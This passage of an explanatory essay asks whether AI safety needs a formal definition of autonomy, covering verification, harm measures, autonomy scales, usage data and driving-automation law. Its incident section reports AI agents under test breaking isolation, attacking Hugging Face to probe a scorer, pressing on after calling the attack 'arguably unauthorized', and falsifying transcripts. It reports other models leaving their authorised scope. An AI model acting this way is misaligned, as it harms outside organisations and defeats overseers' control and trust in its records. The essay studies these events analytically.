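where B means "the agent believes", I means "the agent intends", ◇ means "at some future time" and □ means "at all future times". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it will never intend to achieve φ.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that it believes it can leave an area only if it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a woman under the rubble, it leaves her behind, and the proof still holds. They accept this because people also judge that a rescuer acts safely if she makes the safest choice she can with the information she has, even if she turns out to be wrong. Engineers must separately establish how accurate the robot's sensors are.

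The method can also reveal faults. When Fisher and colleagues tried to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, they found that a request to move elsewhere during a repair could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

For the travel agent, this approach might close the gap that the spending limit leaves. Suppose the agent believes that emailing the colleague in marketing would take the trip over budget, and its specification counts going over budget as bad. An engineer could prove, without a model of the colleague, that the agent will never decide to send the email. However, an agent with no beliefs about the budget would pass the same test. Designers could make an agent "safe" by keeping it ignorant, so somebody also has to check that its beliefs are accurate and cover what matters.

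The proof also requires a program whose beliefs and intentions a checker can read. Fisher and colleagues note that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque, so their method doesn't carry over directly to an agent built on a language model. An advocate of formal definitions could claim some support from the theorem because, although it has no symbol for autonomy, it requires exact accounts of belief and intention, which describe the nature of the agent in much more detail than a running total of payments does.

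### Defining harm instead

The formula also contains the word *bad*, which somebody has to define for each application. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that harm needs a formal definition because autonomous systems, unlike people, "do not have an informal understanding of harm that informs their actions". This resembles the argument for defining autonomy. The premise fits a route planner better than a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing about harm. However, nobody can rely on a language model to act on what it has learned.

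Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) had already proposed a definition of harm in *Counterfactual harm*. They illustrate it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

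To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under some default action, such as giving no treatment. In a simplified form, the expected harm of an action is

E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))],

where *U* measures how well off the person is and E is the average over everything that might happen. The maximum ensures that the formula counts only people who end up worse off, so the patients a treatment saves can't cancel out the ones it kills. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. It also saves 40% of patients, compared with 30% for the first, which is why the survival rates come out equal.

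The distinction matters outside medicine too. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an investment for a woman called Alice. It can increase or reduce the amount at stake, cancel the investment, or make a trade that is guaranteed to add $10 to her return. An assistant that avoids uncertain returns will never choose the trade, and may cancel a good investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that avoids causing harm never lowers her expected return.

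Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under mild conditions, any objective that ignores what would otherwise have happened will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the system can retrain. They also show that a system can sometimes avoid harm with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

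The result depends heavily on the default. The travel agent's forged letter saved the company £70. If the saving came entirely from the air fare, the airline lost £70 compared with a full-price sale but gained a customer compared with flying an empty seat. The letter therefore harms the airline under one default and benefits it under the other, although it is fraud under both.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level. They consider disagreement about the right level a strength of their definition, because it shows what people are arguing about. In one example, Bob's self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but he would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. His injuries would have been much worse if it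 had done nothing, but he says he could have avoided any crash if it had alerted him. Bob and the manufacturer could agree about every physical event and still disagree about whether the car harmed him, if he compares his injury with a safe journey and the manufacturer compares it with the collision.

The two definitions also treat causes differently. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing does no harm under a simple comparison of outcomes. Under their test of causation, an analyst can hold some actual facts fixed, including that the rebels never attacked. The refugees would then have survived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths.

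Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate version of their measure for complicated cases. They object that the rival definition sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful, is practical only for simple models, and can't handle the continuous range of doses in their drug example.

Neither definition depends on whether the actor is autonomous, so both apply to a doctor as well as to a machine. Both require a causal model and a measure of how well off each person is. A hospital might have these for a choice between two treatments, but the company couldn't supply them for an agent that can email anyone. The company can enforce a budget without a general definition of harm.

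### Aims that name agency

Some safety aims do include the disputed concepts, although the agency may belong to people rather than machines. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI system can do what people intend and still leave them with less control over their future. People's intentions depend partly on their surroundings, so changing those intentions may be the easiest way for a system to satisfy them.

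For example, the travel agent might learn that the employee usually accepts the first hotel on its list. It puts the same chain at the top every time, and after a year she no longer considers any other. The agent has never disobeyed her, so a proof that it follows her instructions would still hold. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, an AI that was truthful and put no pressure on anyone could still drastically change people's values, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than others.

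Mitelut and colleagues want developers to make preserving human agency a separate objective, and they offer what they describe as the first formal definition of interactions that do so. A system that optimises for human agency needs a precise measure of it, and its objective won't protect anything that the measure leaves out. This supports the demand for formal definitions, but of human agency rather than AI autonomy. Mitelut and colleagues also think that AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge which interactions preserve people's agency, which would give up some of the control they aim to protect. A company with a more modest aim could make its AI travel agent list hotels in random order without defining either agency or autonomy.

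Another possible aim is for AI systems to respect people's boundaries, perhaps in the sense that Critch made precise with his measures of leakage. An AI then could not change or spy on what is inside a person, except through channels that the person controls. This would forbid drugging someone, for instance, but not sending the email to the colleague in marketing, since his inbox is a channel he controls.

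A clever AI that aimed to hurt a woman could also do so without affecting her directly. Suppose it learns from public records where she scattered her mother's ashes, has the place dug up, and makes sure she never finds out. It has changed nothing inside her boundary and taken no information from it. Some people would deny that this hurts her, but she would probably have paid a lot to prevent it.

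Designers could add a rule about ashes, but a sufficiently clever AI would think of methods they hadn't foreseen. They also can't extend each person's boundary to cover everything that person cares about, because people want incompatible things. If one neighbour wants to keep a tree and another wants to cut it down, no AI can respect both boundaries once each includes the tree.

Reliable protection would therefore have to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt her, which means controlling how it acquires goals that concern her. This is the strongest reason so far to formalise something close to autonomy, because Luck and d'Inverno define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. Designers would need to know what counts as a goal in a trained network and how training or later experience could produce one. But they could forbid any goal of hurting people, whether the AI generated it or adopted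 it from someone else, so they still wouldn't have to decide whether the AI was autonomous.

### Guaranteed safe AI in 2026

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a plan for proving that AI systems behave safely. The plan combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a way to verify that a system meets the specification in that model. The specification could limit spending, harm or intrusions across boundaries, and it need not mention autonomy.

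Shields already have all these parts on a small scale, so their progress gives some idea of how close the plan is to working. Könighofer and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the best methods could handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications might require far more. Engineers had only recently begun to apply shields to robots and self-driving cars. Systems with several agents are especially difficult, because most verification problems become undecidable when control is spread among them. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Pranger and colleagues still describe shielding as a prominent technique but argue that people also need to understand a system's behaviour before they can trust it.

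Billions of states are very few for an agent that uses language. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. A model can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety; a drone's shield, for example, can usually ignore the temperature. It is much harder to say in advance which words in an email to a colleague can safely be ignored. In 2026, a company can prove that its AI travel agent won't charge more than £500 to the card, but it has to rely on testing and supervision for what the agent writes to people.

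## Measurements and incidents from agents in use

A company that relies on supervision has to decide how closely to watch an agent, and later check whether anyone watched it that closely. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, and none of them uses a formal definition of autonomy. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real companies, so we can ask whether a definition would have helped prevent these break-ins.

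### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* measures an agent's autonomy by how far its designers meant it to work without involving the user, meaning whoever made the request. Each of its five levels gives the user a different role. As an operator, the travelling employee plans the trip and the agent looks up fares when she asks. A collaborator shares the work, perhaps by booking the hotel while the agent books the flight, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can't take over, but the agent asks about her preferences as it works. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs her consent for something important, such as a payment. An observer can read the agent's log and switch it off, but can't otherwise influence it.

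The paper also proposes a way to find an agent's level. A tester chooses a success rate, say 90%, and runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If the agent reaches 90%, it belongs at the top level. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then preferences as well, and so on, until the agent reaches 90%. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its level.

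This procedure doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability, although Feng and colleagues want to treat them separately. A better model could raise the travel agent above 90%, and so to the top level, without any change to its permissions. The level alone is also a poor measure of risk. In one of the paper's examples, one agent can earn money without help, while another can do so only after a user clicks to approve. The first has a higher level, but the two are about equally risky if the user will approve anything.

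Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. This requirement fits Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that an agent's autonomy depends on its resources as well as its code.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

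Mitchell and colleagues base their five levels on what the model controls instead of what the user does. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on the program. At the second it chooses between two paths, at the third it chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They claim that risks to people increase with the level.

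To support the claim, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They organised these around 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety, and judged how more autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that more autonomy increases the risk for nine values and brings both new benefits and new risks for the other five. For example, an agent saves its user time, but if it makes a chain of mistakes, finding and fixing them may take longer than the time saved.

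Many of these judgements are plausible, but they aren't measurements, and some are debatable. The paper rates the risks of humanlike behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explains that even the simplest systems carry them. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The incident is a strong reason to keep a person involved in launching nuclear weapons, but it can't show that risk rises at every step from a chatbot to a program that writes its own code.

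### Scores from source code

An inspector can also estimate an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rated applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from language models. Each application was rated lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its component agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how easily people can see what it is doing. Many of the ratings depend on a few settings in the code. For instance, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, never, or only when it is about to finish.

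Three researchers rated ten applications. To measure how well they agreed, Cihon and colleagues used a statistic called kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P* is how often two raters agree and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.64 overall, but ranged from 0.67 for how the agents interact down to 0.30 for actions.

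The low value for actions matters because the actions an agent can take are central to the harm it can do, but a rough calculation suggests that the raters didn't disagree about them especially often. In the final scores, eight of the ten applications were "higher" for actions and two were "middle". Raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a kappa of 0.30 means that the real raters agreed about 78% of the time. The scores for how the agents interact were more evenly spread and chance agreement was about 38%, so a kappa of 0.67 corresponds to about 80%. The raters may therefore have agreed almost equally often on both. Part of the problem with the actions attribute is that nearly every application could run arbitrary code, which leaves few differences to detect. Cihon and colleagues add that developers often build their own tools,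 which makes the code harder to review.

They also noticed that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. Composio, however, consistently overrode a default that confines the code an agent runs to a protected container. Cautious defaults in a framework can therefore make many agents safer, and choosing them doesn't require a definition of autonomy.

Code inspection has limits too. Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues themselves ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after each click, and suggest the answer may depend on what people are approving.

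### One agent on two scales

GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, shows how much the choice of scale matters. Cihon and colleagues gave it the highest autonomy rating for actions, because it can run code, and the lowest for human involvement, because it always consults a person. Those ratings make it fairly easy to place on the other two scales. The table compares it with a version of the travel agent that books trips overnight with a fixed set of tools, where the employee can only read its log or switch it off.

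| System | What the model controls (Mitchell and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Academic | Level 5: it can write and run code | Level 2 or 3: collaborator or consultant |
| Overnight travel agent | Level 4: it chooses among tools that people provide | Level 5: observer |

The two scales rank the systems in opposite orders. GPT-Academic's place on the second scale is also uncertain, because an AutoGen agent that asks for input can continue after a delay if its developer has set an automatic reply. An agent that "always consults" may therefore proceed without human input when nobody is at the keyboard.

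Both rankings are valid, because one scale measures what an agent could do and the other measures who is in a position to stop it. An engineer who used only the first would worry about GPT-Academic and might overlook the travel agent, which spends money all night. She can learn more by keeping both scores. She would then check which files and networks GPT-Academic's code can reach, and who reviews the travel agent's payments and how soon.

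### How people supervise agents

Autonomy scales describe what an agent's design permits, which may be quite different from how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines usage records for Claude, the company's language model. The study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how independently an agent operates, and it doesn't attempt a precise formal definition. It treats autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the software, so the same model can be more autonomous in one office than in another.

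Much of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes software. One measure is the length of a turn, which is how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, and then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

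Time is a poor measure of autonomy, as the study acknowledges, because it also depends on the model's speed. If a model writes 2.5 times as fast and nothing else changes, a 45-minute job takes 18 minutes. The agent then appears much less autonomous, although it does the same work with the same supervision.

The study also measured how supervision changes with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether agents gain or lose autonomy as their users gain experience therefore depends on which measure is used. Anthropic attributes the pattern to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking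 every step. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks.

Counting interventions, which some researchers have suggested as a way to measure autonomy, would miss this change. The count also doesn't distinguish useful corrections from wasted ones. Among Anthropic's internal users, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. At another company, fewer interventions might instead mean that nobody was paying attention.

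A separate sample of 998,481 actions covers agents built by Anthropic's customers. People appeared to be involved in 73% of actions overall, but the share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications, and when Anthropic's researchers checked some by hand, they found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none.

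Claude also rated actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each group of similar actions. Here are four of the groups.

| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the health of a computer system | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

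These groups come from the extremes of the data, so they don't show how risk and autonomy are related overall. They do show that a rule aimed only at highly autonomous agents would cover some low-risk uses, such as meeting reminders, and miss some high-risk ones, such as those involving dangerous chemicals. One group, made up of attempts to build a hidden way to steal access keys into ordinary software, scored high on both risk (6.0) and autonomy (8.0). Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest cases were security tests.

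The table doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, who ask what happens when people give up control of a system. Moving chemicals would presumably be more dangerous if nobody supervised it. People may also grant autonomy mainly where mistakes do little harm, so autonomous agents would look safe in the data even if autonomy made every task riskier. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the supervision while keeping the task the same.

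### Whom people hold responsible

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied an AI system's autonomy in a fictional story while keeping the harm the same. Each of 159 people in Britain and the United States read one of three versions. In all of them, an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In the low-agency version, a user tells it to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium version, the user only tells it to make money and the AI chooses the method. In the high version, the AI decides by itself to seek power and hacks the accounts to pay for it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and the user each caused the loss and deserved blame.

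| Agency of the AI | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| High | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People shifted responsibility from the user to the AI once the AI chose the means. Whether the AI also chose the goal didn't significantly change how far they saw it as the cause. Luck and d'Inverno's definition of autonomy depends entirely on where goals come from, so ordinary judgements of responsibility don't seem to follow it.

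Carro and Lagnado interpret the shift as an effect of autonomy, but the user's intentions changed too. He orders a crime in the low-agency version but makes an innocent request in the medium one. People might have blamed him less for that reason alone. A cleaner test would have him order the crime in both versions and let the AI choose only how to carry it out.

In another of their experiments, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the user's causal rating fell to 25.0, about half what it was when the AI was a single system, even though he did nothing different. This gives some support to Timaite and Castelle's worry that descriptions of AI systems can shift blame. A company could make its customers seem more or less responsible by describing its AI as one system or several. Adding a negligent developer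 to the story also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

These experiments measure opinions, which matter to juries and voters, but they don't show how to stop the hacking. To do that, an engineer needs to state what the AI may do, regardless of who would be blamed if it did something else.

### Scope as a working substitute

Users also need to know an agent's scope, which consists of the actions, resources and purposes that someone has authorised. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what their agents could do, and hesitated to give instructions because they didn't know how far the agents might go. These people lacked a clear idea of their agents' scope, and a definition of "agent" or "autonomy" would have done little to give them one.

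The travel agent's scope might include booking flights and hotels (actions) with the company card and its own email account (resources) for trips the manager has assigned (purposes). Buying forty tickets to study cancellations is then out of scope because no assigned trip requires it. This holds whether the agent buys them on its own initiative, to improve, or because a stranger's email suggested it.

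Scope is easier to apply than autonomy because the company decides what it is, and an auditor can compare it with a record of what the agent did. But software can enforce some parts of it much more easily than others. Let *S* be the set of authorised combinations of an action *a*, a resource *r* and a purpose *p*. An agent stays in scope if every step it takes satisfies

(*a*, *r*, *p*) ∈ *S*.

A payment-control program has access to the ticket and the card but usually not the purpose. It can only check whether some authorised purpose exists for that action and resource. Buying a ticket with the company card is allowed for an assigned trip, so the program also approves the forty tickets. To enforce the purpose, someone has to require a trip number with every purchase or examine the agent's reasoning.

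Scope can also be unclear or incomplete. The company may never have thought to forbid forged letters, and the instruction "write to the airline" appears to permit them. The designers must decide whether the agent should treat anything they didn't mention as allowed, as forbidden or as a reason to ask. These problems are common in writing specifications, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much they matter in practice.

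### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mitchell and her co-authors worked there when they wrote their paper. The tests measured how well the agents could exploit flaws in software that OpenAI had assigned to them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a member of Redwood Research, another such organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

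Many of these agents were supposed to exploit a flaw that couldn't be exploited, so they looked for ways to cheat. Most already had the secret code that proved success, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the attack was pointless because the version of the scorer that OpenAI used didn't check the method.

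METR describes agents that recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. This contradicts, at least for some of them, an earlier article in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents didn't know they were hacking and were just completing a task. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on towards its goal. Another noted that its instructions covered the assigned target and not outside companies. It paused, and then a different agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

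Most of the problem was that the agents didn't stay within a scope they understood, though words like "arguably" leave a little room for doubt, and an explicit ban on touching other companies' systems might have stopped a few of them. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly elaborate forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the test environment. The agents also rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents would have had less reason to look for the scorer if they could have reported a task as impossible and received credit for being right.

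Enforcement also failed, because the agents got around the controls meant to keep them apart and off the internet. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

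A definition of autonomy would probably have added little. OpenAI already knew that no one would approve each of the agents' steps, so it relied on isolation. Some existing measures of autonomy would even have been misleading. For example, Barber and Martin's score falls as more agents share a decision, so it would have dropped as the group grew more dangerous.

The best argument for a definition concerns the agents' goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information that might help the group. A monitor that could detect when an agent had acquired a new goal might have flagged these agents, but its designers would need to specify precisely what counts as a new goal. Luck and d'Inverno tried to formalise something close to this. However, a monitor that checked only whether each action served the assigned task would have caught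 the same agents, as would one that detected them sending any messages.

These conclusions rest on a single case with imperfect records. Agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it examined. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says the report identifies any omissions important to its conclusions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

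Even perfect records would leave the causes uncertain. They could show that an agent had an impossible task and then cheated, but not whether it would still have cheated with a solvable task, a clearer instruction or different training. Researchers would have to rerun the same models under changed conditions to find out. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to do this, and to have access to staff and training data. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Case reports are also biased, because people don't write them about agents that stayed within their scope.

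### Real targets and a cancelled release

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The misconfiguration suggests that enforcement failed, but it could also have made the scope wrong. Suppose our company tests its travel agent by telling it to buy as many tickets as it can, but someone has mistakenly loaded the real card instead of a dummy. An agent that follows its instructions will spend real money. If it notices that the card is real and keeps buying, it also has an alignment problem. We can't tell from the word "misconfigured" which of these happened at Anthropic. The first calls for checking the test environment and the second for changing the model's training, and neither requires a theory of autonomy.

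In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The developers must have known the scope well enough to recognise violations, and they could decide to withhold the model without settling how autonomous it was. This is good evidence that developers can use scope to make some practical decisions that people might expect to require a definition of autonomy.

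It is weaker evidence that such tests can provide assurance. A model that fails gives its developers a good reason not to release it, but a model that passes may only have passed because the violations are rare. Suppose testers watch 1,000 independent runs and see no violation. The highest violation rate *p* that this result leaves reasonably possible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

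which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%. If people then used the model for a million similar tasks, it could still leave its scope about 3,000 times. That estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

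## Laws and technical standards that regulate autonomy

A developer can withhold a model based on its own judgment of what counts as acting outside the model's scope. Legal definitions have to be more robust, because a law must also bind people who would rather it didn't apply to them. For more than a decade, governments and standards bodies have been writing rules in ordinary language for machines that act without step-by-step direction. If safety required a formal definition, these rules should fail in ways that a formal definition would fix.

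### Grading cars without calling them autonomous

The best-known scale of automation is J3016, a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The standard advises against the word "autonomous" because, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), popular language, state laws and the industry all use it differently. SAE also prefers to name the task being automated instead of the vehicle, because a car may have an automated feature that is switched off.

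J3016 relies on three other terms. The dynamic driving task, whose definition ANSI (2018) reproduces, is everything someone must do from moment to moment to drive in traffic. It includes steering, braking and watching for hazards, but not deciding where to go. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. The fallback, as SAE International's *J3016* (2016) defines it, is the response when the system fails or the car leaves those conditions. The user or the system must either keep driving or bring the car to a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

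With these terms, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes six levels. The table simplifies them.

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervise continually |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise continually |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction |
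| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing, even if something fails |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The levels of driving automation measure different things at different points, although they are numbered as a single scale. Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes who deals with a failure, while moving from level 4 to level 5 changes only where the car can go. A level 4 shuttle that never leaves an airport has a higher number than a level 3 car that crosses a continent on motorways. This causes no problems as long as people use the levels to look up who must do what, not to measure autonomy.

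The level also depends on the role the designers gave the driver, regardless of what she does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while a level 1 system controls her speed still has the role of driver. This is a sensible way to assign duties, but it predicts crashes poorly because a level 2 car remains at level 2 even when its driver is asleep.

SAE's J3016 classification of driving automation excludes automatic emergency braking because such braking acts only for a moment and doesn't take over the driving. Yet the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe lacked emergency braking. An inspector could have classified the car's driving automation correctly without learning this. SAE states in J3016 that the document is not a safety standard.

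### From definitions to driving rules

In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The two texts have different legal effects. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which the forum establishes by vote. Each participating country then begins its own process for putting some or all of it into national law, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

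The other text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the regulation cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the UN regulation defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can continuously perform the whole driving task. The regulation separates features that need a fallback user from features that don't. If a fallback user fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. This makes the difference between automation levels 3 and 4 a legal one, because a person's duty changes between them.

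The safety requirement is also in plain words. Within its operating conditions, the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. "Competent" has no formula, and one might expect regulators to replace it with a test that a car either passes or fails. But suppose competent drivers kill one person every 100 million kilometres. If a test fleet drives *n* kilometres without a death, its operators can be 95% confident that it does no worse only if

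(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 300 million kilometres. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need almost seven years, and a major software update could make the results out of date.

The UN texts therefore rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring after sale and a "safety case", according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In a safety case, the manufacturer identifies hazards, explains how the design deals with them and supplies evidence. This resembles the design-oriented approach, but an official checks the argument. It has the same weakness, since the document will omit any hazard that nobody thought of.

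The people who register and police vehicles still want labels. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) praised the draft for defining what a system must do "without getting mired in classification debates", but also asked for each automated driving system to have an official SAE level, recorded against the vehicle, and for testable criteria to separate level 3 from level 4. These positions are compatible because an engineer can examine a braking system without knowing the SAE level, while a police officer at the roadside needs to know quickly whether the person behind the wheel was supposed to be ready to drive.

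The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives "autonomously" a usable definition in ordinary English. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. This is a single threshold, although Interface's brief proposing levels for AI agents describes the UK's vehicle Acts as grading cars by level.

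The same test would work fairly well for the company's travel agent. An employee who reads the log the next morning is not monitoring with a view to immediate intervention, so the agent would count as autonomous overnight. The case is harder if a manager has the log open on a second screen while she writes a report. A court would have to decide whether she was monitoring in that sense, and writing the definition in formal logic would not settle the question.

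### Level 2.9

China offers a clearer example of a classification causing harm, though the definitions were not especially vague. Carmakers there advertised "L2.9 smart driving", according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. J3016 has no level 2.9. The name suggested that the car could almost drive itself, but the driver still had all the duties of level 2. After accidents, manufacturers often argued that the feature was only an assistant and that the driver should have been paying attention.

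In October 2025, a Changan car using driving assistance hit a broken-down lorry in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi, killing a family of three. The driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 360 metres. Official investigators named distraction and over-reliance on the system as the main causes.

A sharper boundary between levels 2 and 3 would not have made the car detect the lorry. The problem was the mismatch between what the level required of drivers and what the advertising encouraged them to believe. Measuring attention did not solve this either, because some systems judged whether a driver was attentive from small pulls on the steering wheel. This operational definition has the same flaw as counting the travel agent's questions, since a driver can pull on the wheel while looking at a phone.

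China has since issued mandatory standards for both kinds of system. The one for level 2 takes effect in January 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the one for levels 3 and 4 follows on 1 July and requires a system to match a competent and attentive human driver. This second standard sets more detailed requirements for each level than the UN rules. Manufacturers will bear some legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4, which gives them a reason to build safer systems but could tempt them to sell a capable system as level 2 and leave the liability with the driver. Regulators can reduce that temptation without redrawing the boundary between levels 2 and 3 by imposing duties on level 2 too, as China has done.

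### Who selects the target?

The US Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2023. The directive still defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. Such a weapon generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the directive exempts some types, including certain defences against incoming missiles.

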